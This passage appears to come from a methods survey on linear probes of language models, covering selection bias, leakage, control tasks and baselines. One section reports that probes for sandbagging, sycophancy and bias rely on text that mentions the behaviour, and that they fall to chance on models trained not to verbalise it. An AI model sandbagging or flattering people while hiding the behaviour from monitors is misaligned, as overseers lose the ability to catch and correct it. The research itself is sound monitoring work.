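A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the layer without using the test examples. In nested cross-validation, the researcher holds out each part of the data in turn, runs a second cross-validation within the remaining parts to choose a layer, trains a probe at that layer, and scores it once on the held-out part. The average score has no selection bias because no part influences the choice of the layer it is used to test. The gap between the ordinary best-layer score and the nested score measures how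 much the search inflated the result.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (*Character Information in Language Models*, 2026) measured a similar gap and found it small. They probed 16 models for facts about the spelling of words, such as the last letter, using about 800 examples per task and 12 layers per model. They divided the words into three folds and, for each fold, chose the layer with the highest accuracy on the other two. The best layer's ordinary accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher than the accuracy from this procedure, depending on the task. They acknowledge that the procedure was not fully nested, because the probes used to choose the layer for each fold were trained partly on that fold.

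Even so, a small gap is plausible here. With 800 examples, an accuracy has a standard error of at most 1.8 points, and the best of 12 independent, equally good layers would gain at most 2.9 points on average by chance. Correlation between layers reduces this gain. The result is therefore weak evidence about a study with 100 examples and 40 layers.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, also report negligible bias, but their evidence is weaker. They reduced language models' representations to a few dimensions and probed them for whether an answer was correct. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC 0.005 higher than nested cross-validation for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower for GPT-2 Large. According to the main text, the inner loop chose both the layer and the number of dimensions, but the appendix lists only the number of dimensions. More importantly, the ordinary score always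 used eight dimensions, so it was not the best of several scores. The lower score for GPT-2 Large suggests that eight was a poor choice for that model, but it does not show how much picking the best of many layers would have inflated the AUC.

### When almost any direction separates the classes

A probe can pass a permutation test that includes the layer search and still provide little evidence for the researcher's conclusion. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found an example in automatic fact-checking. Some fact-checking systems use a language model to split a passage into short claims before checking each one. Yen wanted to know whether the model sometimes replaces information in the passage with information learned in training.

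Yen had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write biographies of well-known people, altered a year in 176 of them, and asked the model to split them into claims. When the instructions told the model to correct mistakes, 4.3% of its claims contradicted the passage in this way. Under five other instructions, the figure was at most 0.5%, so when the model contradicted the passage, it was mostly following instructions.

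Researchers had already studied a similar conflict in question answering with NQ-Swap, a data set that contains two versions of each question. In one version, the accompanying text gives a wrong answer that conflicts with what the model remembers. Yen trained a logistic regression at each layer on 852 representations from NQ-Swap and applied it to the biography claims without retraining. A high score would suggest that both kinds of conflict involve the same mechanism.

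At layer 28, the last layer, the probe distinguished 67 contradicting claims from legitimate ones with an AUC of 0.94. Yen also built a matched control, in which all claims came from the same kind of biography and the same instruction, and compared 108 claims in which the model had restored the original year with 62 in which it had copied the altered one. The AUC for this comparison was 0.98 (95% interval 0.96 to 0.99). A permutation test that took the best of 21 layers on every shuffle gave a p-value of 0.0005 for both comparisons, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can produce.

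Yen then replaced the probe with 1,000 random directions. On the matched control at layer 28, the middle 95% of them had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91. The standard error formula gives a range of 0.41 to 0.59 for scores unrelated to the labels.

Random directions can score this high, or this low, when the two classes are far apart. Let Δ be the vector from one class mean to the other. Along a direction w,

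d-prime = (w·Δ) / (standard deviation of w·h within a class)

For a random w, the numerator is as likely to be negative as positive, so the AUC is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. The AUC tends to be further from 0.5 when Δ is longer relative to the spread within each class. If the scores are normally distributed, AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91 correspond to d-primes from −1.9 to 1.9. Random directions would give roughly this range if the class means were as far apart as a typical claim is from its own class mean.

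The classes in this study were easy to separate. Probes that Yen trained on the claims themselves had AUCs of 0.98 to 1.00 on the matched control at every layer. They also scored 1.00 at telling apart claims from two versions of the biographies, a comparison that involved no conflict.

To see whether the transferred probe did better than random directions, Yen corrected for the 21 layers with Holm's method, a less strict variant of Bonferroni's. The outcome depended on how Yen drew the random directions:

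| Random directions | Layers that pass | Corrected p-values at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to point anywhere | 28 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| Matched to the variation in the NQ-Swap data | 28 | 0.03 and 0.01 |
| Matched to the variation among the claims | None | 0.19 and 0.15 |

Each row gives two p-values, one for the comparison with legitimate claims and one for the matched control. Directions that follow the variation among the claims are harder to beat, probably because the difference between the classes accounts for much of that variation.

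Some evidence suggests that the result at layer 28 is more than an accident. Yen tried the probe on claims without conflict, where the model had either copied a detail from the passage or added one from memory. The AUC at layer 28 was only 0.665, so the probe was not simply distinguishing copying from remembering. But Yen did not test whether it was detecting the model's prediction of the next word, which the model computes directly from the last layer. Yen had earlier chosen a layer by held-out accuracy on NQ-Swap, which selected layer 20, where the AUC on the matched control was 0.63.

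Stable scores don't show that the probe has found the signal either. When Yen regenerated all the claims five times, the AUC at each layer listed in the main results had a standard deviation of at most 0.025. But the AUC of a random direction would be just as stable, because any fixed direction separates similar claims about equally well each time.

### Shuffled labels and random directions

Label shuffling and random directions led to different conclusions about the same probe because they test different hypotheses. Yen also used a third comparison, with probes trained on shuffled NQ-Swap labels.

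| Comparison | What the researcher replaces | What a high score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the test labels | The labels of the test examples | The scores differ between the classes only by luck |
| Draw random directions | The probe's weights | An arbitrary direction would do as well |
| Shuffle the training labels and retrain | What the probe learned from the labels | Training on the same examples with meaningless labels would do as well |

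On the matched control, many random directions would pass a label-shuffling test. A single direction needs an AUC of about 0.58 to pass at the 5% level, and by the normal approximation above, nearly 40% of random directions reach it. Their scores really do differ between the classes, but this does not show that a random direction represents a conflict between text and memory.

The comparison a study needs depends on its claim. If a researcher trains and tests a probe on the same task and claims only that the property is decodable, label shuffling is the right test. In that case, high AUCs from random directions only show that the property is easy to decode. If the researcher trains a probe on one task and claims that the same direction works on another, the probe must score higher than directions unrelated to the first task. The best-layer scores of Nayan and colleagues on their second data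 set need this comparison too, because they trained those probes on other prompts. A larger test set would not replace this comparison, because it makes each AUC more precise but does not bring the AUC of an arbitrary direction closer to 0.5.

Retraining on shuffled labels is a demanding comparison for a transferred probe, but it takes many repetitions. Yen trained 100 such probes per layer for the corrected test, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/101. Multiplying by the 21 layers raised it to 0.21, so no result could have passed. The test needed at least 419 probes per layer.

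### Related examples in training and test data

Held-out data protect against overfitting only if the test examples are new to the probe. If test examples closely resemble training examples, the probe can score well by memorising, a problem known as leakage. Acharya and colleagues saw this in an early experiment with only about 100 different words. Under random splits, the same words appeared in both training and test data, and a probe on Qwen3-8B identified each word's most frequent letter with 100% accuracy. When the team kept the test words out of the training data, accuracy fell to 35.8%, compared with 30.9% for always giving the most common answer.

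That second score was also misleading, because the probe had so few words to learn from. With a pool of 6,000 words and no overlap, accuracy was 84.5%, against 25.6% for always giving the most common answer. The experiments also used different numbers of examples and different layers, so the pool's size may not explain the whole change.

Leakage can also push a score below chance. The two versions of each NQ-Swap question are almost identical but have opposite labels. When Yen assigned the versions to training and test data independently, the probe at layer 8 had a test accuracy of 24.4%. Accuracy rose to 56% when Yen kept both versions of a question on the same side of the split.

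Suppose each example in a dataset has one near-copy, and a researcher puts a random 80% of the examples in the training set. About 80% of the test examples then have a near-copy in the training data. Suppose the probe gives each of these the label of its near-copy and guesses on the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. If near-copies have the same label, as paraphrases do, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. If they have opposite labels, it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The probe has learned nothing general in either case. Splitting the data by question, statement or word fixes both problems because it keeps related examples together.

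### Scores below 50%

A balanced data set can produce scores below chance even without near-copies. Suppose a data set has 50 positives and 50 negatives, and a classifier always predicts the more common label in its training data. If the researcher leaves out one positive for testing, the training data contain 49 positives and 50 negatives, so the classifier predicts "negative" and is wrong. It makes the same kind of error when each of the other examples is left out in turn, so its accuracy is 0%. In a fixed, balanced data set, any label overrepresented in the training part is underrepresented in the test part.

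*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) investigates whether language models represent the XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. As a control, Marks scrambled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and trained probes on the scrambled model. The probe for whether a statement was true scored below 50%, and a reader on the forum LessWrong asked how that was possible.

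Marks suggested that the probe was relying on individual words. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If eight go into the training data, including all five true ones, the probe may learn that statements about India tend to be true. It would then get the two left for testing wrong, because both are false. Such accidents were easy to learn because each representation had 5,120 numbers and the data set had only 3,000 statements. As a check, Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs of a different kind, and the scores far below 50% did not recur.

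Reversing the predictions does not fix these failures. Yen's probe at layer 8 would then appear to be 75.6% accurate, but the advantage would disappear on new questions, which would have no near-copies in the training data.

A similar problem probably affected a comparison in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), which studied probes for whether a question can be answered. One of its data sets consists of pairs of maths problems that differ by a small edit, and only one problem in each pair is answerable. A classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUC of 0.24 on this data set. The team takes this as evidence that the classifier cannot tell the paired problems apart, but a classifier that finds nothing should score about 0.5. The researchers describe balancing the labels in each fold but do not mention keeping pairs together, so the classifier had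 probably trained on the partners of its test problems. If so, 0.24 is too low a baseline and overstates the probe's lead over the classifier by at least 0.26.

When a researcher trains a probe on one data set and tests it on another, a score below chance needs a different explanation. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on single questions and tested them on conversations in which the user gradually reveals the necessary information. At the middle and late layers, the AUC was between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of four models. They conclude that the direction for a missing piece of information is reversed in conversations. They may be right, but an arbitrary direction could give the same result if the two classes are far apart. Yen's transferred probe had an AUC of 0.18 at layer 11, which was significantly below 0.5 but still within the range of AUCs for random directions.

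## What must a probe beat besides random guessing?

A permutation test shows only whether a probe beats chance, even when the test repeats the whole search over layers. A probe can pass by memorising which label goes with which word, recognising the format of a question, or detecting something the model is about to print anyway. To test one of these explanations, researchers build a baseline that gives the score the explanation could produce by itself, then check whether the probe scores higher than that baseline.

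| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same probe on random labels (a control task) | The probe memorised the labels |
| A probe on an untrained network | The network's training contributed nothing |
| A probe on the input embedding (layer 0) | Individual words reveal the label without any context |
| A classifier that sees only the text | Words or formatting reveal the label without the network |
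| The model's own output confidence | The output already reveals what the probe reads |

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn a task that the network never learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the original work on control tasks, compares this to training a neural network to classify a camera's photographs, which doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images.

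Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a task a probe could learn by itself. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using ELMo, an early language model that produces a representation of each word in its sentence. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever that word occurred, so "ran", in their example, has label 10 in every sentence. They drew these labels with the same frequencies as the real parts of speech so that neither task had an easier mix of labels.

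ELMo could not have learned these random labels in training. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and remembering its label, which works only for words in the probe's training data. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
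| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random labels. Its lead on the real task may therefore come from memorising words. On a second task, finding which other word in the sentence each word depends on, a non-linear probe did better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

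A probe that can memorise random labels may still solve the real task by reading the part of speech, so low selectivity does not prove that the probe memorised the real task. Selectivity also depends on the representation. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily in the first layer because that layer is closer to the input.

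Researchers also disagree about whether a probe should be simple. Lee and Kondor (2026) note in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that information-theoretic accounts of probing favour richer probes because these reveal more of what a representation contains. A powerful probe is therefore suitable for testing whether information is present, but researchers who want to know whether the network represents it in a form that is easy to use have a reason to prefer a simple probe. Selectivity was designed for this second purpose.

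Control tasks are harder to design for the balanced binary tasks discussed here, because the label usually belongs to a whole statement. If every statement gets its own random label, nothing a probe memorises will help it with new statements, so its control accuracy is 50% however flexible it is. The random labels must instead belong to something that appears in both the training and test data, such as the person or country a statement mentions. Even then, a control task can't detect a confound such as word frequency or text length, because the random labels are unrelated to these by construction, while the real labels may be closely related to them.

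### Untrained networks and the input embedding

A network with random weights still computes a representation that usually retains a lot of information about the input words. A linear probe with access to thousands of activations can often recover some of that information. If a probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its score is no evidence that the network learned the property during training. Marks's scrambled LLaMA-2-13B, which produced the puzzling scores below 50%, was a baseline of this type.

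*Designing and Interpreting Probes* reports an early example of such a tie, in which a non-linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.0% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on a version that mixed in each word's context at random. Selectivity was 10.8 points higher on the trained layer, so the probe there had much less access to word identity and probably relied more on something else to reach the same accuracy. The accuracies alone would suggest that the trained layer encoded almost nothing about parts of speech.

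Lee and Kondor used an untrained network to check a method for moving probes between models. They trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, then used unlabelled texts to fit a linear map that carried the probes over to other models. These are the AUCs on Mistral 7B, a model from a different developer, and on a randomly initialised network:

| Property | Mistral 7B | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.972 | 0.511 |
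| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Content that needs moderation | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.669 | 0.522 |

The random network explains essentially none of the sentiment score, but on harmful content it reaches 0.132 above chance, nearly half of Mistral's 0.273. Random weights can't encode an idea of harm, so this part of the score probably comes from the words themselves. A probe trained directly on the random network might score higher, because it would not go through a map from another model.

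If a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, training made a difference. The probe may still be detecting the topic, style or source of a text instead of the intended property, because training makes those easier to detect too.

The input embedding, often called layer 0, is the list of numbers that a language model looks up for each token before any layer processes it. In most current models, a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so a probe on layer 0 can use the token's identity but not its context. Better performance at later layers shows that context helped.

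The layer-0 baseline can be misleading. Many researchers probe only the last token of a prompt, and their prompts often all end with the same words, such as "Your answer:". The layer-0 representation is then identical for every example, so a probe on it must score exactly at chance on a balanced task. Accuracy will seem to emerge in later layers even if they have only copied information about earlier words to the last position. A fair layer-0 baseline averages the embeddings of all the tokens in the prompt, which is similar to counting how often each word appears.

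### Classifiers that see only the text

The most common text-only classifier is a linear one trained on word counts. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the text and less if many other texts contain it. A classifier using only word frequencies beat the median probe in Laubrock's study of AI-written chat messages.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) scored every probe against baselines like this. Kazei put 784 factual questions to small language models, which sometimes refused to answer and sometimes confabulated (confidently gave a wrong answer). The probes read the representation of the last token of the prompt, before the model generated anything. Each probe had to beat the strongest of four classifiers that had no access to the representation. One used word counts, one used features such as the year and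 length of the question, and the other two added the subject area and the expected difficulty.

The table shows how much more accurate the probe is than the strongest baseline, in percentage points. The last two rows are for two public sets of trivia questions.

| What the probe predicts | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or confabulation, Kazei's questions | 7.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
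| Correct or incorrect answer, PopQA | 4.4 | not tested | 24.9 |
| Correct or incorrect answer, TriviaQA | 9.6 | not tested | 21.3 |

Llama's 2.2-point lead is within the variation between cross-validation folds, and so is Qwen's 2.4-point lead in predicting correct answers on Kazei's own questions. The same kind of probe can therefore add a great deal for one model and almost nothing for another, and you can't tell which from its raw accuracy.

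Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline can also show when information appears in a model's representation. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide when to speak. Just before the model began reasoning about its decision, a probe predicted that decision with an AUC of 0.664, and a text-only classifier reached 0.631. For a version trained to decide without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 at the same point in the prompt, and the text-only classifier reached 0.621. By that point, the second model's representation evidently contained its decision, which was not easily available from the words.

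For the reasoning model, the AUC rose to 0.976 by the end of its reasoning. By then the model had written out its thoughts, so a text-only classifier should have been given that text too. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at that point may only recover what the model has just written.

This problem matters for probes meant to catch behaviour that a model conceals. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes meant to detect sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. In many evaluations, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning mentions the behaviour, so a probe can succeed by detecting that text. Removing this text lowered the AUC by between 8 and 38 points, depending on the setting.

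The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the AUC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74. The two evaluations used different models as well as different text, so the missing text may not explain the whole drop. Still, an AUC of 0.51 is almost exactly chance, so the sandbagging probe was useless on models that don't verbalise the behaviour, which is where someone would most need it.

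### A probe that clearly beat word counts

A probe's score doesn't always come from vocabulary. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six data sets from other sources, including medical reports, social media posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

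A simple classifier based on word counts reached 88.9% accuracy on the synthetic conversations, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes. But the best word-count classifier that the team trained on this data did far worse than the probe on the six outside data sets, where the probe's average AUC was 0.916. The probe must have picked up something about stakes that still applies when the vocabulary changes.

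A stronger text-only baseline closed the gap with the probe. McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, the same model they probed, to judge the stakes of the conversations, and its average AUC was 0.929. The probe's advantage over that baseline was efficiency, since it reuses activations that the model computes anyway and needs about a millionth of the computation of the larger text-based monitors.

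### What a tie with a text classifier means

A representation contains no information about the text that isn't already in the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could always match the probe, if only by running a copy of the network. A probe that beats a word-count classifier therefore shows that the network has made something easy to read that word counts do not capture. This result is more impressive when the text classifier is stronger.

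If the probe only ties with a classifier that uses word counts, its score is no evidence that the network computes anything beyond which words appear. Someone who only wants to flag similar texts could use the word counts instead, with less computation. But the tie doesn't show that the network lacks the property. If nearly every positive example contains a telltale word, both classifiers will score close to 100%, and the probe can't do much better than the word counts whatever the network represents. The researcher then needs examples in which the words don't reveal the label.

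Two classifiers can also reach the same score using different information. Suppose a probe and a text classifier each have a d-prime of 1, which corresponds to an accuracy of 69%, and their scores are normally distributed and independent within each class. Adding the two scores gives a d-prime of √2 and an accuracy of 76%. If the probe had only picked up the information the text classifier already gets from the words, adding its score would not have improved accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues averaged their probe's scores with those of small fine-tuned language models, and the combination did better than either alone, so the two were making different errors.

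### The model's own output

A probe may beat every text-only classifier by detecting what the model is about to output. Kazei's probe for refusals in Qwen3-1.7B worked best at the last layer, from which the model directly computes its next token. Kazei found that the ten tokens this probe's direction promotes most are all versions of "as", and Qwen's refusals almost always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe did beat a classifier given only the question by 7.4 points, but the probability of "As" as the next token might predict refusals just as well, and that comparison can't test this.

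For probes that predict mistakes, the obvious baseline is the model's confidence, such as the probability of its most likely next token. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with such output-based scores in their study of hidden factual knowledge, and the probe did better. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's score remains after accounting for confidence.

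Carmichael's probes predicted a model's loss on each token, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The measure was the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss. To control for confidence, Carmichael used a partial correlation. If the probe's score has a correlation of a with the loss and b with the model's uncertainty, and uncertainty has a correlation of c with the loss, then the correlation that remains after removing uncertainty is

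(a − b·c) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

For example, if a is 0.5, b is 0.6 and c is 0.7, the remaining correlation is 0.08/0.57, or 0.14. A probe with a correlation of 0.5 would then add little to what the output already shows.

In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 when Carmichael controlled for confidence and for the overall size of the activations. Nearly all of that fall came from confidence. Across 14 models, the same control removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, from 43.8% in GPT-2 to 75.8% in the most affected model. Controlling for how evenly GPT-2 spread its probabilities over all possible tokens reduced the correlation further, to 0.211.

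These percentages should not be applied to probes for truth or deception. Loss and confidence come from the same output probabilities, so confidence is bound to predict loss well. A label from outside the model, such as whether a statement is true, has no such built-in link to confidence.

The control also changed which models looked easy to monitor. In Pythia, a family of models trained for research, the remaining correlation was between 0.21 and 0.38 in six configurations but about 0.10 in three training runs of another configuration. Carmichael treats correlations up to 0.15 as undetectable, because random probes and probes trained on shuffled labels can score about that high.

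A useful monitor should catch mistakes that confidence monitoring misses. Carmichael reports that in question answering, a probe trained on Wikipedia text flagged 20% of answers and caught about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring missed. But flagging 20% of answers at random would catch about one in five of those errors, so the result doesn't by itself show that the probe is a useful addition.

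A probe for future mistakes has to predict them better than the model's confidence does only if the researcher claims that the probe reveals something hidden from the output. The weaker claim, that future mistakes can be decoded from a representation, can be true even if confidence is what makes them decodable.

### When the format and the label coincide

Some confounds are so closely tied to the label that no baseline can separate the two. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined whether language models represent three kinds of reasoning differently: deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation). For each kind, they took 250 questions from a different public data set, as is common in this research: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for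 abduction.

At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy (permutation test, p < 0.0002). The probe read the last token of the prompt, and its accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers. Because all the prompts ended with the same words, we would expect this rise even if the later layers only carried information about the question to the last token.

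Sahoo and colleagues suspected that the probe was detecting which data set each question came from. A probe trained to identify the source also scored 100%, but this was guaranteed because the two sets of labels were identical apart from their names. To remove the effect of format, they used a regression to predict each representation from three features: the source of the question, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction from the representation and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with a chance level of 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained the entire result.

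That conclusion doesn't follow, because the regression would have removed the signal whatever its cause. With the source as a feature, the regression can predict each data set's average representation, and subtracting the prediction gives all three data sets almost the same average. Since each data set is also one class, the classes no longer differ on average. For example, if a single activation has values 5, 6 and 7 in one class and 1, 2 and 3 in another, subtracting the class averages of 6 and 2 leaves −1, 0 and 1 in both.

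A linear probe such as logistic regression depends on differences between class averages. If the training classes all have the same average, its best weights are zero, and it gives every example the same prediction. The new probe would therefore have fallen to about 33% even if Qwen3-14B represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that controlling by regression may remove genuine signal, and suggest controlling only for the number of options and response length. But a probe could then still recognise the data sets by their vocabulary, so a high score could again come from either the data set or the kind of reasoning.

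The study's figure for the number of options is also hard to explain. LogiQA and ARC questions have four options, and αNLI questions have two. A classifier that sees only this number can identify every abductive question and guess between the other two kinds, for an accuracy of

(1 + ½ + ½) / 3 = 67%

Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3%, the score a classifier would get by giving the same answer every time, so something must have gone wrong in training or scoring. In any case, the number of options can't be the whole explanation, because a probe restricted to the four-option questions was still nearly perfect.

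For further evidence, the team matched each piece of the model's written reasoning to the most similar of three descriptions, one for each kind of reasoning. The match was correct 42.5% of the time. They call this only slightly above chance and infer that the model reasons similarly on all three data sets. With 750 independent pieces of reasoning, the standard error is 1.7 points, so 42.5% is more than five standard errors above the chance level of 33.3%. The written reasoning therefore did differ between the data sets, though it might have differed in subject matter rather than in the kind of reasoning.

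Sahoo and colleagues are right that 100% accuracy here is no evidence that the model represents kinds of reasoning, but they haven't shown that it doesn't. With only one data set for each kind, nobody can tell whether the probe is detecting the kind of reasoning or the data set, even with a better probe or a more careful regression.

### Varying the format and the property separately

To separate the explanations, a researcher needs a crossed design, in which each format occurs with each label. Suppose a task has two formats and two labels, and a probe learns from data in which each format always has its own label. The table shows what the probe would score on different test sets if it had learned to read only the format or only the label.

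| Test set | Reads only the format | Reads only the property |
|---|---|---|
| Format and label coincide as in training | 100% | 100% |
| All four combinations equally common | 50% | 100% |
| The pairing is reversed | 0% | 100% |

The two probes score the same in the first row, which is the usual kind of held-out test. A score of 50% in the second row shows that the probe learned the format, but the property may still be decodable, because the format may have been easier to learn. The researcher can check this by also training a probe on all four combinations, where the format no longer helps.

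McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes messages, matched in language, tone, style and approximate length. They then trained probes on one variety, such as messages in a single language, and tested them on the others. None of the four factors significantly affected accuracy. The languages included English and Hindi, which share almost no written words, so a probe that transfers between them can't be relying on particular words.

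Crossing removes only the confounds that the researcher thought to vary. In handwritten tests, the high-stakes probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the team deleted the word "emergency". GPT-4o also generated both the training messages and their labels, so any pattern in its output that correlates with high stakes could have helped the probe.

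Studies of whether a model knows an answer typically combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. "Correct" then means almost the same as "before the cutoff", and a probe can succeed by detecting a recent date. To separate the two, Kazei added obscure questions about events before the cutoff, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about later events.

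The confound was weaker but remained. By our calculation from the published counts, the cutoff alone predicts correct answers with an AUC of 0.66. Yet using the cutoff is no more accurate than always predicting a wrong answer, because most answers were wrong on both sides of it. Researchers should therefore score a baseline with the same measure as the probe. Qwen's probe led the strongest baseline by 3.0 points on questions from before the cutoff, where the date could no longer help, but trailed by 2.5 points on the obscure questions. Both gaps are within the variation between folds.

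### Reporting the gap

A probe's result is easiest to judge as the difference between its score and the strongest baseline's, with a confidence interval for that difference. Separate intervals for the probe and the baseline are a poor substitute because some examples are hard for both classifiers and others are easy for both, so their scores tend to rise and fall together across test sets. A paired interval accounts for this by comparing them on the same examples.

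For accuracy, only the examples on which the two disagree matter. If the probe alone is right on b examples out of N and the baseline alone is right on c, the gap is (b − c)/N, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Suppose the probe scores 75% and the baseline 70% on the same 400 independent examples, with 40 that only the probe gets right (b) and 20 that only the baseline gets right (c). The gap is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval from 1.2 to 8.8. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would widen the interval to −1.2 to 11.2, which would not rule out equal accuracy.

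For AUC, the researcher can bootstrap the test set, score both classifiers on each resample, and subtract one AUC from the other. The middle 95% of the differences is the paired interval. Mendi and Bent's AUCs before reasoning were 0.664 for the probe and 0.631 for the text, with spreads of 0.034 and 0.053. These separate spreads can't show whether the gap of 0.033 is real, but a paired interval could.

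The resampling must also reflect the right kind of uncertainty. Kazei repeatedly drew class-balanced subsets from the same pool of questions and reported the range of the gaps. For Llama 3.2 3B, this range excluded zero for questions from before the cutoff, where the gap was 11.4 points, and for the obscure ones, where it was 12.3. When Kazei resampled individual questions instead, both gaps were consistent with zero. Drawing subsets shows how much the gap depends on the choice of subset, while resampling questions shows how much it might change with new questions.

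Searching over layers can also inflate the gap between a probe and its baseline. Kazei's probe came from the best of 29 layers, while the baseline was the best of four classifiers, so even a useless probe would come out slightly ahead on average. With shuffled labels, leads of about one point appeared by chance. Choosing both the layer and the baseline on training data removes this advantage.

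## Does a weak score mean a weak signal or a weak probe?

Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.58 on a test set large enough to rule out luck. Barez and colleagues point out that a low score can mean either that the representation lacks the information or that the probe is not expressive enough to find it. The probe may also have had too few training examples or read the wrong token, or the labels may be wrong. A researcher can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the score rises.

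### A more flexible probe

A linear probe can fail badly where a nonlinear probe succeeds, as happened with a small text classifier built as an interpretability puzzle. The network predicts eight properties of a short text, such as whether it contains a question or mentions food. At one of its layers, linear probes had an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven properties. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and a probe with a hidden layer had an AUC of 0.987.

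The network stored whether a text mentions a country along the same direction as whether it mentions food. Among texts that don't mention a country, those that mention food lie far to one side and those without food lie far to the other. Texts that mention a country lie close to the middle, whether or not they mention food. The two country classes therefore have nearly the same average, so a linear probe can't tell them apart. Squaring a text's position along this direction gives a single number that predicts the country label with an AUC of 0.976.

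The nonlinear probe's success shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the network computes the property. If a layer encodes two independent features linearly, a probe with a hidden layer can compute their XOR even if the network never does. In the puzzle, the network's later layers predict the country label with over 95% accuracy, so the network does use the information.

A flexible probe can also memorise, so it needs a control task. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe for an object's colour had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, depending on the language model. With shuffled labels, the same kind of probe scored 88% to 99%.

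If a flexible probe does no better than a linear one, a nonlinear code is a less likely explanation for a weak score. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studies language models' medical errors, a nonlinear probe raised the AUC for detecting correct answers only from 0.720 to 0.734. But flexible probes have more weights to fit and sometimes do worse. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested both kinds on word counts from captions describing where objects are. Logistic regression scored 0.359 on the paper's measure of spatial information, and a network with two hidden layers scored 0.218.

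### More training data

A linear probe with too few training examples will find a poor direction. To see how poor, take a probe whose weights are simply the difference between the two class averages. Suppose that the D activations vary independently and equally within each class, and that the best direction has a d-prime of d. With n training examples, half from each class, errors in the estimated averages tilt the probe away from the best direction. Its d-prime on new examples is then about

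d / √(1 + 4D/(n·d²))

The table gives the resulting AUC for 4,000 activations.

| Training examples | AUC if the best direction has 0.92 | AUC if the best direction has 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

With 100 examples, an AUC of 0.59 is therefore compatible with a strong signal. A learning curve, which plots the score against the number of training examples, can be flat at the beginning as well as at the end. In the last column, going from 100 to 1,000 examples barely changes the score, even though the best direction scores well above chance. Real activations are correlated, so probes usually learn faster than this.

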